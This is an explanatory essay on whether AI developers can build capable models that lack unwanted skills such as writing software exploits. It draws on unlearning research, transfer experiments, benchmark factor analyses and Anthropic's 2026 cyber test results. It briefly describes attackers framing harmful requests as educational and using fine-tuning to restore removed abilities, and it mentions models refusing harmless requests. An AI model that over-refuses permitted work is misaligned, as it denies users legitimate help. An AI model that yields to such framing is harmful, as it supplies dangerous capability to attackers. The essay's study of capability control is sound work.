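# Whether a capable AI can be built with only the wanted capabilities

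## What the claim says and how it can be tested

General-purpose AI systems can answer questions, summarise documents, translate, and write and repair software. Their developers choose the training data and method but not each resulting ability, though many would like to. A hospital that wants help with reading scans, for example, doesn't need a system that can also plan a cyberattack. *On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud et al., 2025) treats the creation of "strong, yet narrow, AI systems" as a research problem. The claim is that nobody can currently build a capable, robust system with only the capabilities its developer wants. On this view, wanted and unwanted abilities develop together, and attempts to separate them either fail or harm the wanted ones.

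One example would be a coding assistant that can repair security flaws but not exploit them. Suppose a shop's website looks up customers by pasting whatever a visitor types into a database command. A visitor who types a fragment of command language instead of a name can make the database return everyone's records. To repair this, the assistant has to notice that typed text can turn into a command, rewrite the lookup so that the database treats the text purely as text, and check that the attack no longer works. An attacker also needs to notice the flaw, and checking the repair means attempting a small attack. OpenAI acknowledges in its December 2025 post *Strengthening cyber resilience* that defensive and offensive work often rely on the same knowledge and techniques. Such knowledge is called dual-use because it serves both beneficial and harmful ends. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) add in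 *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* that a model without a detailed understanding of vulnerabilities might fail to recognise them in new places.

Repairing and exploiting overlap, but an attacker also has to get past defences and stay unnoticed, and a repairer doesn't. Entanglement is the degree to which two abilities or behaviours depend on the same data, skills or weights, so that changing one changes the other. Experiments are needed to determine how entangled repairing and exploiting are.

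### How a language model is made

A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text and outputs a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. These probabilities depend on the model's weights, the numbers that set how strongly each of its internal units affects others. Large models have many billions of weights, which start with random values before training.

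Training adjusts the weights. The training program feeds the model a passage, compares its prediction with the token that really came next, and computes a loss, a number that is large when the prediction was bad. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true token. A probability of 0.1 costs about 2.3, and a probability of 0.5 costs about 0.7. The program then works out the gradient, which records for each weight how the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. Every weight takes a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

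new weight = old weight − step size × gradient

Training then moves on to the next batch of text. The formula rewards better predictions, whatever arrangement of weights produces them, and has no term for any particular skill.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describe the stages of a full development run. Developers first collect and clean the data, and can remove dangerous material as they do so. They then pretrain the model, which is the first and largest stage of training. The model learns to predict text from billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which continues text but makes a poor assistant. Post-training turns it into an assistant or an agent. Developers show it examples of good answers and use reinforcement learning, which rewards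 outputs that people prefer or that a program can check, such as code that passes its tests. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen dataset. It costs much less than pretraining, and anyone who has the model's weights can do it, including someone who wants to restore a removed ability.

A programmer who wants an email program without its calendar can find the calendar's files, delete them, and trace every place that still refers to them. The developer of a language model has a file of numbers, called weights, with no labels such as "database attacks". Training on each batch of text, whatever its subject, changes many of the same weights. Barez and colleagues also distinguish knowledge from capability. They argue that knowledge, such as a single fact, is often stored in a fairly definite place, while a capability arises when many pieces of knowledge from different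 fields work together, and so it spreads more widely through the weights. A model might therefore rebuild an exploit from basic programming concepts that nobody would think of deleting.

Even if there is no list of a model's skills, the model could still have separate parts for them. Training could gather a skill in one region of the weights without anyone planning it, and a developer can try to make this happen.

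### What a system can do and what it tends to do

A capability is what a system can do when someone directs it to a task and it tries. A behaviour is what it tends to do. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin (2024) argue that a model has a capability exactly when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". This condition matters for testing. A coding assistant that declines to write an exploit may lack the skill, or it may have the skill but have been trained to decline, so a test of capability has to rule out the second explanation.

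The test also has to measure the capability in question. Harding and Sharadin imagine a man, Kevin, who is supposed to tell genuine Ming vases from forgeries. If his examiners show him only Yuan vases, his success is evidence of that ability only to the extent that the two kinds of vase are alike. For the same reason, a multiple-choice quiz on security is weak evidence of whether a model can break into a server.

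*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) models the difference between abilities and tendencies mathematically. In standard test theory the probability of success is σ(a(θ − b)), where θ is ability, b is the difficulty of the task, a sets how sharply success depends on the gap between them, and σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. More ability never lowers the probability of success, but a tendency can be too weak or too strong. The paper therefore multiplies two such curves for a tendency, one that rises at a lower limit and one that falls at an upper limit, and rescales the product so that it peaks at 1. One test item offers a choice between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30, and a 1% chance of $500, which are worth $10, $15 and $5 on average. An over-cautious system takes the first and a reckless one takes the last, so both do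 worse on average than a system that takes the second, even if all three can calculate the averages.

The coding assistant's willingness to work with dangerous-looking code is a tendency of this sort. If it is too reluctant, it refuses to repair such code, and if it is too willing, it writes attacks for anyone who asks. A developer may change this willingness without changing the assistant's capabilities. Yet people cite reports that a model has stopped producing exploits as if it had lost the ability to write them.

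"Robustness" is similarly confusing because it can refer to robust performance or to durable removal. Performance is robust if it holds when conditions change or an adversary interferes. For example, the assistant still finds the flaw in an unfamiliar programming language, or in code where someone has planted misleading comments. Removal is durable if the capability stays removed despite attempts to bring it back. According to the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), removal should ideally withstand attacks designed to extract the knowledge, novel situations such as a question in a foreign language, and small amounts of fine-tuning. An assistant could pass all these tests and still fail to repair the first unfamiliar program it was given. Bengio and colleagues use "robustness" for behaving safely in a wide range of circumstances, whereas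 *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) uses it for resistance to attempts at recovering removed knowledge.

### Capability control and alignment

Alignment is the effort to make models follow human intentions and values. Companies usually pursue it in the same post-training in which they try to suppress dangerous abilities. In *Position*, Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) argue that capability control should be a separate goal. They point out that alignment depends on context. An answer that suits a classroom may be unethical or illegal elsewhere, and attackers exploit this by presenting harmful requests as educational. Capability control sets a limit that applies in every context. Their example is detailed guidance on making human pathogens more lethal, which no user should get for any reason.

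Developers can limit a model's capabilities through its training data, its weights, or the surrounding system, for instance with a filter that blocks certain outputs. A filter leaves the capability in the weights, so anyone who can download the weights can run them without the filter. Siddiqui and colleagues distinguish suppression, which hides a capability, from removal, which erases it. Building a system with only the wanted capabilities would require removing the unwanted ones or preventing them from forming.

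Siddiqui and colleagues argue that even a fully aligned model needs separate limits on its capabilities. Some people hold that such a model would decline harmful requests by itself. They reply that aligned models are open to attack exactly when they judge context, so the backstop should not rest on the same judgement. That seems right. Their conjecture that capability control, not alignment, causes most of the performance loss in post-training is less convincing. They cite refusals of harmless requests as a sign of this, but a model that refuses such a request has also misread what its user wants, which looks like an alignment failure too.

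The other objection, which is close to the claim itself, is that knowledge in large models is so diffuse and interconnected that nobody can remove a hazardous capability without degrading general reasoning. Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge that perfect removal is difficult, but argue that making a capability hard to extract protects against most realistic attackers, whose resources are limited. This may well be sound security policy, but it changes the goal from removing the capability to making it hard to extract. A developer who asked for an assistant that *cannot* exploit flaws would still have one that can be made to do so with some effort.

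### Three strengths of the claim

The strongest version of the claim is that wanted and unwanted capabilities cannot be separated even in principle. On this view, no data, method or budget could produce an assistant that repairs flaws well but cannot exploit them, because the skill of repairing flaws includes the skill of exploiting them. One sound counterexample, in a model of any size, would disprove this, provided that the wanted skill held up under changed conditions and the unwanted one stayed absent. The two skills would also have to draw on the same knowledge, so chess programs that can only play chess, which have existed for decades, don't count.

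If "repairing" a flaw includes proving that it is real by triggering it, then the wanted skill includes part of the unwanted one by definition, and no experiment could separate them. The developer has to define the two skills so that they don't overlap, perhaps with the line between triggering a flaw in a test copy and taking over a stranger's machine.

A more cautious version of the claim is that nobody can separate capabilities with existing methods at frontier scale, meaning in models about as large and capable as the best in use. Success in a small model would not refute this version, although a series of models in which separation got easier with size would weaken it. Refuting it would require a frontier model that does the wanted work robustly and from which determined attackers cannot recover the unwanted skill. Failed attempts support it only to the extent that people tried hard and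 tried different methods. Because this version covers only existing methods, a new method could make it false next year even if it is true now.

The mildest version of the claim is that developers can separate capabilities, but only by losing some wanted ability. An experiment counts against this if it permanently removes the unwanted capability and the model still does everything else, including the most closely related skills, as well as an otherwise identical untreated model. This version would also be wrong if developers couldn't separate the capabilities no matter how much wanted ability they gave up. Extra computing time doesn't count as lost ability, because a company can buy more of it and still have an undamaged model. A lasting separation that lowers wanted ability by ten points would support the mild version and refute the bold one.

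### Scoring an attempt

The usual scoring method comes from research on unlearning, which changes a trained model's weights so that it loses chosen knowledge or skills. Researchers assemble a forget set, data representing what the model should lose, and a retain set, data representing what it should keep. Any wanted ability lost in the process is called collateral damage. *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* (2026), for example, tests forgetting with the cyber and biology parts of WMDP, a collection of multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge, and tests retention with MMLU, a broad exam in academic and professional subjects. To compare methods fairly, the researchers chose settings that gave each method a similar MMLU score, then compared how much each had made the model forget.

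Suppose a method cuts the assistant's score on a forget test about exploits from 70% to 30%, and its score on a retain test of general programming from 80% to 78%. Neither result means much by itself. Scrambling the weights would lower the forget score just as well but leave the model useless, and doing nothing would keep the retain score at 80%.

The two scores need interpreting even when they are reported together. With four options per question, guessing yields 25%, so the model has gone from 45 points above chance to 5. If the questions required written answers, guessing would yield almost nothing, and the same scores would mean the model had kept more than two fifths of its original performance. A model that never trained on the forget set is a better baseline than chance. *Evaluating the Defense Potential of Machine Unlearning against Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) makes that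 model's score the target, and *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) measures forgetting by comparison with a model trained only on the retain data. Such a model might score 40% on the exploit questions by reasoning from knowledge of ordinary programming. A score of 30% would then be suspiciously low, because the method may have taught the assistant to avoid correct answers, which requires some remaining knowledge of them.

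The two lost points on the retain test can also hide a large loss in one skill. Suppose the test has 1,000 questions, 50 of them about finding and repairing security flaws, the one skill the developer was trying to protect. Before the method was applied, the assistant got 40 of those 50 right. Two points are 20 questions, and if all 20 are among the 50, the method has cut the assistant's score on that skill from 80% to 40%.

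Neither test measures durability. Suppose someone fine-tunes the treated assistant on a hundred examples of exploits and its forget score climbs back to 68%. The method may have only hidden the skill, or the examples may have taught it afresh. To interpret the recovery, the tester should also use the same examples to fine-tune the model that never saw the forget set. If that model's score climbs as fast, the examples are enough to teach the skill from scratch, and the treated assistant's quick recovery is no evidence that the method left anything behind.

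## Why training for one skill brings others

The most direct way to get a system with only one skill is to train it on that skill alone. This fails in practice for some skills, because a network learns them only after simpler ones. *On the creation of narrow AI* demonstrates this with an artificial task in which the researchers control which skills build on which.

### A skill that needs its parts

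The parity of a string of bits is 1 if the string contains an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise. Each input in the main experiment has four control bits followed by 64 task bits. Each control bit stands for one subtask, and each subtask has its own four positions among the 64, with no overlap. When only one control bit is on, the sample is "atomic", and the right answer is the parity of that subtask's four bits. When several are on, the sample is "composite", and the right answer is the parity of all those subtasks' bits. The network is trained only on inputs and right answers, so it has to learn which positions matter.

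For simplicity, suppose the four subtasks use the first sixteen task bits in order, and these bits are 1011 0110 0100 1100. If the control bits are 1000, the network has to output the parity of 1011, which is 1 because it has three ones. If the control bits are 1111, the network has to output the parity of all sixteen bits, which is 0 because they have eight ones.

Learning the 16-bit parity directly is very hard because flipping any one of the sixteen bits flips the answer, so a network that uses only fifteen of them is still right just half the time. Training relies on small steps that each lower the loss a little, but almost no small step lowers it here. The network also has to find which 16 of the 64 positions matter, and there are about 490 trillion possible choices, compared with only 635,376 for a parity of four bits.

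A network can therefore learn four-bit parities, and once it can compute them, it has done most of the composite task. It never has to find the 16-bit rule directly. In the example, the parities of the four groups are 1, 0, 1 and 0. The parity of those four values is 0, which is also the parity of all sixteen bits.

The researchers trained forty networks, each with different random starting weights, on equal parts of the four atomic subtasks and the composite task. Within 2 billion samples, 27 of them learned the composite task. The researchers then trained forty networks on composite samples alone, and none learned it. The successful networks in the first group typically needed no more than about 40 million composite samples, while those in the second group failed after 2 billion.

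The networks in both groups had two hidden layers of units between the input and the output. The first layer could compute the four small parities and the second could combine them. In line with this, networks with a single hidden layer learned more slowly from the mixed data, and only 19 of 40 succeeded. But they still did better than networks trained on composite samples alone, so broad data must also help in a way that doesn't require one layer to build on another.

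*On the creation of narrow AI* describes the task as "fairly contrived" and leaves open whether real tasks show effects this strong. It notes that a self-driving car doesn't need to train on a broad corpus of text. The result is also about efficiency, since composite-only training might work with far more than 2 billion samples.

The experiment is also limited as evidence about unwanted capabilities. The composite skill depends on the atomic ones but not the reverse, so a developer who wants only the atomic skills can leave out the composite samples. An unwanted skill is harder to avoid when the wanted skill depends on it. If an assistant can learn to repair security flaws only after learning to trigger them, a developer who wants the first skill must also train the second. This leaves open whether the developer could remove the unwanted skill afterward.

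### Prerequisites in language models

Language models also seem to need training on both the parts of a skill and the whole. In *Understanding the Role of Reasoning Data in Pretraining*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a one-layer transformer (the type of network behind current language models) on an invented world of 64 entities and 8 relations. Each relation leads from every entity to exactly one entity, as "desk neighbour of" might lead from Ana to Ben. Some training examples gave a single step, and others gave a whole chain with each intermediate answer written out. The researchers included some facts only as single steps, then tested the model on chains that needed those facts. Training on a mixture of single steps and chains worked better than training on either alone. Longer chains required a larger share of single steps, probably because each long chain uses more of the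 training budget and leaves less for covering the facts.

The extra data in that experiment was still about the same small world. In *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity*, Shinnick and Saratchandran (2026) instead trained small language models on abstract data generated by algorithms, using as little as 1% of the pretraining tokens, before moving on to ordinary language. This warm-up raised scores by up to 3.9 points on MuSiQue, a test whose questions require several facts in sequence. It gave no consistent benefit on questions that combine or compare independent facts. Mixing the same data in with the text was far less effective, and using it after pretraining had no benefit.

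As in the parity result, early practice on something simpler makes a later skill easier to learn, but the size of the effect is very different. The parity networks either learned the composite task or didn't, while the language models without a warm-up still learned to answer the questions, only slightly less well.

### What computer code does for other skills

Developers often include code in the pretraining data of models that aren't meant for programming, partly because they believe it improves reasoning. *To Code, or Not to Code?* (Aryabumi, Su and colleagues, 2025) reports that code made up 4.5% of the pretraining mixture for Meta's Llama 2 and 17% for Llama 3. If these developers are right, anyone who wants a model to reason well has a reason to train it on code, which also teaches it to program.

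Comparing existing models can't settle this. Code Llama, for example, is Llama 2 with additional training on code, so the two differ in the amount of training as well as the kind. Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2024), in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?*, instead trained their own models, each with 374 million weights. In one series, they controlled for the amount of training by holding the total data constant at 132 billion tokens, so more code meant less natural language. In the other, they held the amount of natural language constant and added code, so that no model would do badly merely because it had less language to learn from.

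In both series, code helped with tasks that have a formal structure. One was turning English sentences into logical expressions, including sentences with familiar phrases in unfamiliar positions. On the hardest version where the models made real progress, the fitted line rose by about 15 percentage points as the share of code went from none to all. Petty and colleagues found that code barely changed how often the models balanced their brackets, so the gain came from working out who did what to whom. Code also helped with multi-digit arithmetic, although when it replaced language the benefit peaked at a code share of 40% to 50%.

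The models trained on more code did worse at turning active sentences into passive ones, recognising what a speaker implies, and answering general knowledge questions, such as how many legs a horse has. Across the multiple-choice tasks in the constant-data series, code significantly increased the spread of results and the gains on the tasks it helped most, but it did not significantly change the average.

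Aryabumi and colleagues found a similar pattern in models with 470 million weights. A model trained on 25% code did 3.4% better at natural-language reasoning than a model trained on no code, and 3.4% worse on world knowledge, in relative terms. At 75% code, the loss in world knowledge was 31%. The order of training mattered here too. A model trained first on code and then mostly on text beat a text-only model at reasoning by 8.8%, with the same total number of tokens. These recipes differed in a similar way in models with 2.8 billion weights.

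*The Magic Correlations* (2026) compared nine data mixtures. In models with a billion weights, scores on two tests of physical common sense fell as the share of code rose (correlations of −0.94 and −0.77), while scores on a test of social reasoning rose (0.51). With only nine mixtures, a correlation of 0.51 could easily be due to chance, so the losses are better established than the gain.

These experiments support transfer between skills, but not the idea that a model must have all of them. The text-only model of Aryabumi and colleagues scored zero on programming, yet its reasoning was only a few per cent worse than with the best share of code they tried when training from scratch. The separation succeeded, but this was an easy case, because the models were too small to program well anyway and programming is a large topic with its own recognisable files. Removing the code that matters for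 attacks while keeping the code that matters for repairs would be much harder.

### Whether gains in mathematics carry over

Developers often post-train models on mathematics because a program can check the answers. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 20 open-weight reasoning-tuned models that were strong at mathematics and found that most failed to carry their gains over to other domains. Gains carried over more reliably in models trained with reinforcement learning than in those trained with supervised fine-tuning.

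These models differed in many other ways, so the researchers also ran a controlled comparison, training one base model, Qwen3-14B-Base, in two ways on the same set of mathematics problems. For supervised fine-tuning, a larger model wrote solutions, the researchers kept those with correct final answers, and the base model learned to predict them token by token. For reinforcement learning, the base model wrote its own solutions and got a reward when the final answer was correct. The table gives the accuracy of each version in per cent.

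| Test | Base model | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 60.4 | 85.0 | 87.8 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| HeadQA (medicine) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
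| HaluEval (recognising invented facts) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

Both versions became much better at mathematics. The reinforcement-learning version also gained about 11 points in programming, though it was trained on no programming problems. The supervised version lost about 8 points in programming and 27 in following instructions. Training on one subject changed unrelated abilities, and whether they improved or declined depended on the training method.

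Huan and colleagues measure transfer by dividing the average relative gain on other tests by the average relative gain in mathematics. This measure makes the supervised version look better at other kinds of reasoning than it is, because its planning score rose more than sixfold from a very low start and dominates the average. On the other three reasoning tests (science, programming and medicine), its relative gains and losses nearly cancel out.

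It is also unclear whether the planning score reflects a change in the model's ability or only in its tendency to use it. A base model may fail a test only because it doesn't answer in the expected form, and training on worked solutions of any kind could fix that without teaching it anything about planning. Similarly, the fall from 35.7% to 2.3% on HaluEval may mean that the model stopped giving answers that the scoring program could read. The gain in programming is better evidence of transfer, since the base model already solved nearly a third of those problems, but the training may still have taught the model to use existing skill more consistently.

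Huan and colleagues suggest that the two methods differ so much because supervised fine-tuning disturbs the model more, by forcing it to imitate text that another model wrote. On mathematics, the average shift in internal activity from the base model was 19.2 after supervised fine-tuning and 8.5 after reinforcement learning. On tasks that need little reasoning, however, the shifts were 38.2 and 36.9. The two versions differed most in accuracy on those tasks, so the size of the internal shift can't be the whole explanation. On both kinds of task, the reinforcement-learning version's word probabilities did stay clearly closer to the base model's.

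Neither result suits a developer who wants only mathematics. One method also improved programming. The other produced a narrower model, but the developer didn't choose what it lost, and the losses included instruction-following, which a mathematics assistant needs.

### The general factor in benchmark scores

Comparing many finished models gives further evidence, because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on most others. Psychologists found the same pattern in human test scores more than a century ago and called the common element a general factor. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) points out that "general intelligence" in psychology refers to correlations between abilities, not simply to the number of abilities.

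A common way to measure such a pattern is principal component analysis. It starts from a table with one row per model and one column per benchmark. The analyst usually rescales each column to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that with p benchmarks the total variance is p. The first principal component is a weighted sum of the benchmark scores,

w₁ × score₁ + w₂ × score₂ + … + wₚ × scoreₚ

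with the weights chosen to make the variance of this sum across models as large as possible. The squares of the weights have to add up to 1, because otherwise larger weights would always win. The variance of the sum, divided by p, is the share that the first component explains. The second component is the weighted sum with the largest variance among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on.

If every pair of p benchmarks has the same positive correlation r, the first principal component explains (1 + (p − 1)r)/p of the variance. For twelve benchmarks, that share is about 81% at r = 0.79, compared with one twelfth if they were uncorrelated and 100% if they were perfectly correlated.

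This last case is close to a real one. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analysed a July 2026 snapshot of the leaderboard run by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Across the 96 model configurations with scores on all twelve benchmarks, the average correlation between benchmarks was 0.79, and the first component explained 79.4% of the variance. So the large share of variance explained is nearly the same fact as the high average correlation.

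Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports a lower figure in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*. The first component explained about half the variance in the data behind Epoch's capabilities index, which combines 39 benchmarks. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that a single factor explains 75% of the variance across 156 models and ten benchmarks. That is close to Zhu's result, but both analyses use data from Artificial Analysis, so neither independently confirms the other.

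The share of variance that a general factor explains depends heavily on which benchmarks are included. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023) found a general factor that explained 66% of the variance, compared with 40% to 50% in typical human samples. The paper warned that its benchmarks were more alike than the tests in a human battery, which may have inflated the figure. Twelve tests of academic problem-solving would produce a strong common factor even if the same models' untested abilities varied independently.

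The variation left after the first component is small, but part of it has a recognisable pattern. In the data from Epoch AI, the second component had positive weights for tests of operating a computer and doing office work, and negative weights for tests of vision and very hard mathematics. The models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, hence its name, "Claudiness", and the lowest-scoring models were all from OpenAI. The component was only borderline significant when compared with random data of the same shape, and the later components looked like noise.

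Zhu tested whether the remaining differences between models help predict their scores. For four benchmarks meant to resemble paid professional work, a simple average of the other scores explained 77% of the variance in a held-out benchmark, and a representation with three factors explained 81%. The three factors predicted better than the average with linear methods, which fitted best, but worse with methods based on decision trees. A single number therefore describes most, but probably not all, of the difference between these models.

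### From correlation to entanglement

Benchmark scores can be strongly correlated even when the abilities behind them don't depend on each other. Suppose a company sells a bundle of a chess program and a French translator that share no weights, so deleting one wouldn't change the other. If the company improves both every year, the chess and translation scores over ten yearly bundles would be almost perfectly correlated, and the first principal component would explain nearly all the variance.

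AI companies do something similar. They want customers of every kind, so they train each new model on better data for mathematics, programming, office work and much else. Almost any two tests will therefore rank a model from 2025 above one from 2019, even if the skills they measure are unrelated. This means that a wide range of release dates inflates the correlations, as Epoch AI notes in a separate analysis of 17 benchmarks. In that analysis, the median rank correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between those in different categories.

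Zhu tried to remove this trend by predicting each benchmark score from the release date and analysing only what was left over. In a three-factor analysis, this reduced the first factor's share of the variance that the benchmarks have in common from 74.5% to 59.6%. The 95% interval for the drop runs from −5.3 to 32.7 points, so release date could account for anywhere from none to more than 40% of the first factor's original share. When the data had one row per model instead of one per configuration, the drop was 24.1 points.

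Even a precise adjustment for release date wouldn't settle the question. It can remove the effect of a real shared skill, because that skill may be why newer models are better at many things. It can also leave in differences between companies. Of two models released in the same month, the one from the company with more money, data and computing power will probably be better at everything, and that advantage looks just like a general ability in the scores.

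Epoch AI describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so raising it brings improvement everywhere. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and developers must train each one. Benchmark scores look roughly the same in both worlds. Claude models are a little evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's focus on programming agents had not made them exceptional at advanced mathematics. The large sums that developers spend on specialised training data may be stronger evidence, since they wouldn't need to buy data for each industry if one general ability governed performance in all of them. But that isn't conclusive either, because the specialised data could also improve other skills.

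The experiments on code and mathematics are more informative because the researchers changed the training and observed the effect on other skills. The results suggest that reality lies between the deep and contingent worlds. Reinforcement learning on mathematics improved programming, which fits the deep world, but training on text alone produced no programming skill, which fits the contingent one. To the extent that the contingent world is the real one, a developer can avoid an unwanted ability by not training for it, provided that it isn't also a by-product of training for something else.

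## Cyber skill in models not trained for it

Anthropic's 2026 models can be used to test whether cyber skill is a by-product of other training, and they are far more capable than the systems in the experiments on code and mathematics. The company says it didn't deliberately train one strong model on cybersecurity tasks, and it has published that model's scores beside those of models that are better at building attacks. This is a natural experiment, in which the differences between models arose in the ordinary course of business and nobody held everything else constant.

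Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and gave it only to selected organisations because of its cyber skill. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) compares it with Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's model from February. An exploit is a working attack that uses a flaw to make software do something it should prevent. On ExploitGym, a collection of 898 known flaws, Mythos Preview built an exploit for the intended flaw in 157 cases and Opus 4.6 in 15. On ExploitBench, which uses 41 flaws in a component of the Chrome browser, Mythos Preview built complete exploits for 21, and no other model built one in the same setup. Anthropic ran the Claude models itself, but ExploitBench's creators verified those results.

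### By-product or training target

*Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that, according to Anthropic, the company did not train the model on security tasks, and the model's cyber skill grew out of training in coding, reasoning and autonomous work. If that is right, any company that builds a good enough programming agent also gets a capable attacker, even if it doesn't want one.

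A rival explanation is that Anthropic did use reinforcement learning to train Mythos Preview on cyber attack and defence, and that this accounts for most of the leap. The case is circumstantial but reasonable. Reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the result, and checking that an attack worked is much easier than devising one. Software to practise on is plentiful. Anthropic already had closed environments for training coding agents, and it could have turned the cyber tests from its safety evaluations into training tasks. The gains were also uneven, enormous in cyber skill, large in software engineering and smaller in most other areas. That pattern fits targeted reinforcement learning, which can raise one ability steeply, better than a larger pretraining run, which usually raises many abilities modestly.

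The lopsidedness is weaker evidence than it looks, because an exploit succeeds only if every step works. Suppose an exploit has ten steps and a model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. The model then completes the exploit with probability p¹⁰. Raising p from 0.80 to 0.95 raises the completion rate from 11% to 60%, so an ordinary gain in reliability can greatly increase the score on a test that counts only complete exploits.

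Mythos Preview's lead was smaller on other tests. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports results from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. On AISI's hardest set of separate security tasks, Mythos Preview scored 68.6%, against 52.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 48.6% for Anthropic's own Opus 4.7. AISI called Mythos Preview a step up in a field where performance was already improving rapidly.

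The rival explanation also implies that other developers could catch up within about a year, since they would need suitable training tasks more than an enormous model. They did catch up. GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% on the same AISI tasks, within the margin of error of Mythos Preview's score. In September, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI could also build complete exploits by itself.

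Cheng and colleagues, writing for Anthropic in May, also expected models at this level to become widely available within 6 to 12 months. But such a fast spread doesn't favour either explanation, because general progress in programming and deliberate training at several companies would both spread the skill. AISI regards GPT-5.5's result as a sign that cyber skill is increasingly a by-product of general improvement, although a test score isn't enough to establish what a developer trained a model to do.

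### What happened without cyber tasks

Anthropic then tried to limit this skill in models for general release. With Opus 4.7, it experimented with ways of reducing cyber skill more than other skills. Opus 4.7 scored 48.6% on AISI's expert tasks, 20 points below Mythos Preview, but this doesn't show that the attempt worked, because there is no otherwise identical model without the treatment to compare it with. Opus 4.8 followed in May. Anthropic described it as "generally much less capable than Mythos Preview" in cybersecurity, according to CyberScoop.

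Anthropic has been more explicit about two later models. It describes Sonnet 5, from a cheaper tier than Opus, as not optimised for cyber capabilities, and thinks any such skill probably comes from the model's general capabilities. Anthropic writes in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released with the model in July, that it did not deliberately train Opus 5 on cybersecurity tasks. The model still learned from text on the public internet, where people discuss security at length. Removing such text is a separate method with its own experiments.

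The Opus 5 card compares the model with Opus 4.8 and with Mythos 5, the June successor to Mythos Preview. Anthropic ran the tests below with safeguards off, so they measure capability rather than willingness.

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz: targets where the model found a flaw | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80.0% |
| OSS-Fuzz: full exploits | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Firefox 147: at least partial exploits in 250 attempts | 172 | 218 | 225 |
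| Firefox 147: full exploits in 250 attempts | 22 | 131 | 221 |
| ExploitBench: full exploits in 410 attempts | 2 | 99 | 132 |
| CyScenarioBench: challenges completed | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

In Anthropic's version of OSS-Fuzz, the model searches for flaws in about 830 places in open-source software, with no hints about where the flaws are. The model gets some credit for making a program crash and full credit for taking control of it. In the Firefox test, the model receives crashes that an earlier Claude model found and has to produce an exploit. CyScenarioBench, from the security company Irregular, simulates operations in which a model has to plan many dependent steps and recover from its mistakes.

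Opus 5 had no deliberate cyber training, yet it built about six times as many full Firefox exploits as Opus 4.8. On ExploitBench it built 99 full exploits, compared with 2 for Opus 4.8. It closed about 75% of the gap between Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 on ExploitBench, 55% on Firefox exploits and 41% on CyScenarioBench. Sonnet 5, which Anthropic says also had no targeted cyber training, built no full exploits on ExploitBench. Both models lacked much the same training, so the difference between them must come from something else, most likely general ability.

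The rise from Opus 4.8 may overstate the effect of general improvement. If Anthropic continued its Opus 4.7 experiment in Opus 4.8 and then stopped, part of the rise would come from ending the experiment. Still, the rise is hard to reconcile with the idea that a developer can keep a strong programming model from becoming capable of cyberattacks just by not training it on attack tasks.

### Finding flaws and exploiting them

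The OSS-Fuzz results seem more hopeful. Opus 5 found flaws almost exactly as often as Mythos 5 but built fewer than a third as many full exploits. A coding assistant that repairs software needs to find flaws but has much less need to exploit them. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic says the difference is a deliberate result of avoiding direct training on offensive tasks. If so, the two skills are at least partly separable, and Anthropic has kept the one that is useful for repairing software.

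However, the finding scores may be close only because the test can't distinguish between models this strong. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, a stronger model released in September, reports a finding rate of 78.7%, slightly below both Opus 5 and Mythos 5, while its full exploits rose to 17. All three models scored near 80% despite their differing strength, which looks like a ceiling. The remaining flaws may be very hard to find, or the test may not give a model enough time or information to find them. Mythos 5 could then be clearly better than Opus 5 at finding difficult flaws without the test showing it.

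The exploit counts on OSS-Fuzz are also small. If two equally good models produced 17 exploits between them, and the successes were independent, a split at least as uneven as 4 and 13 would occur by chance about one time in twenty. The Firefox result is much firmer, because the difference between 131 and 221 successes in 250 attempts each is too large to be due to chance.

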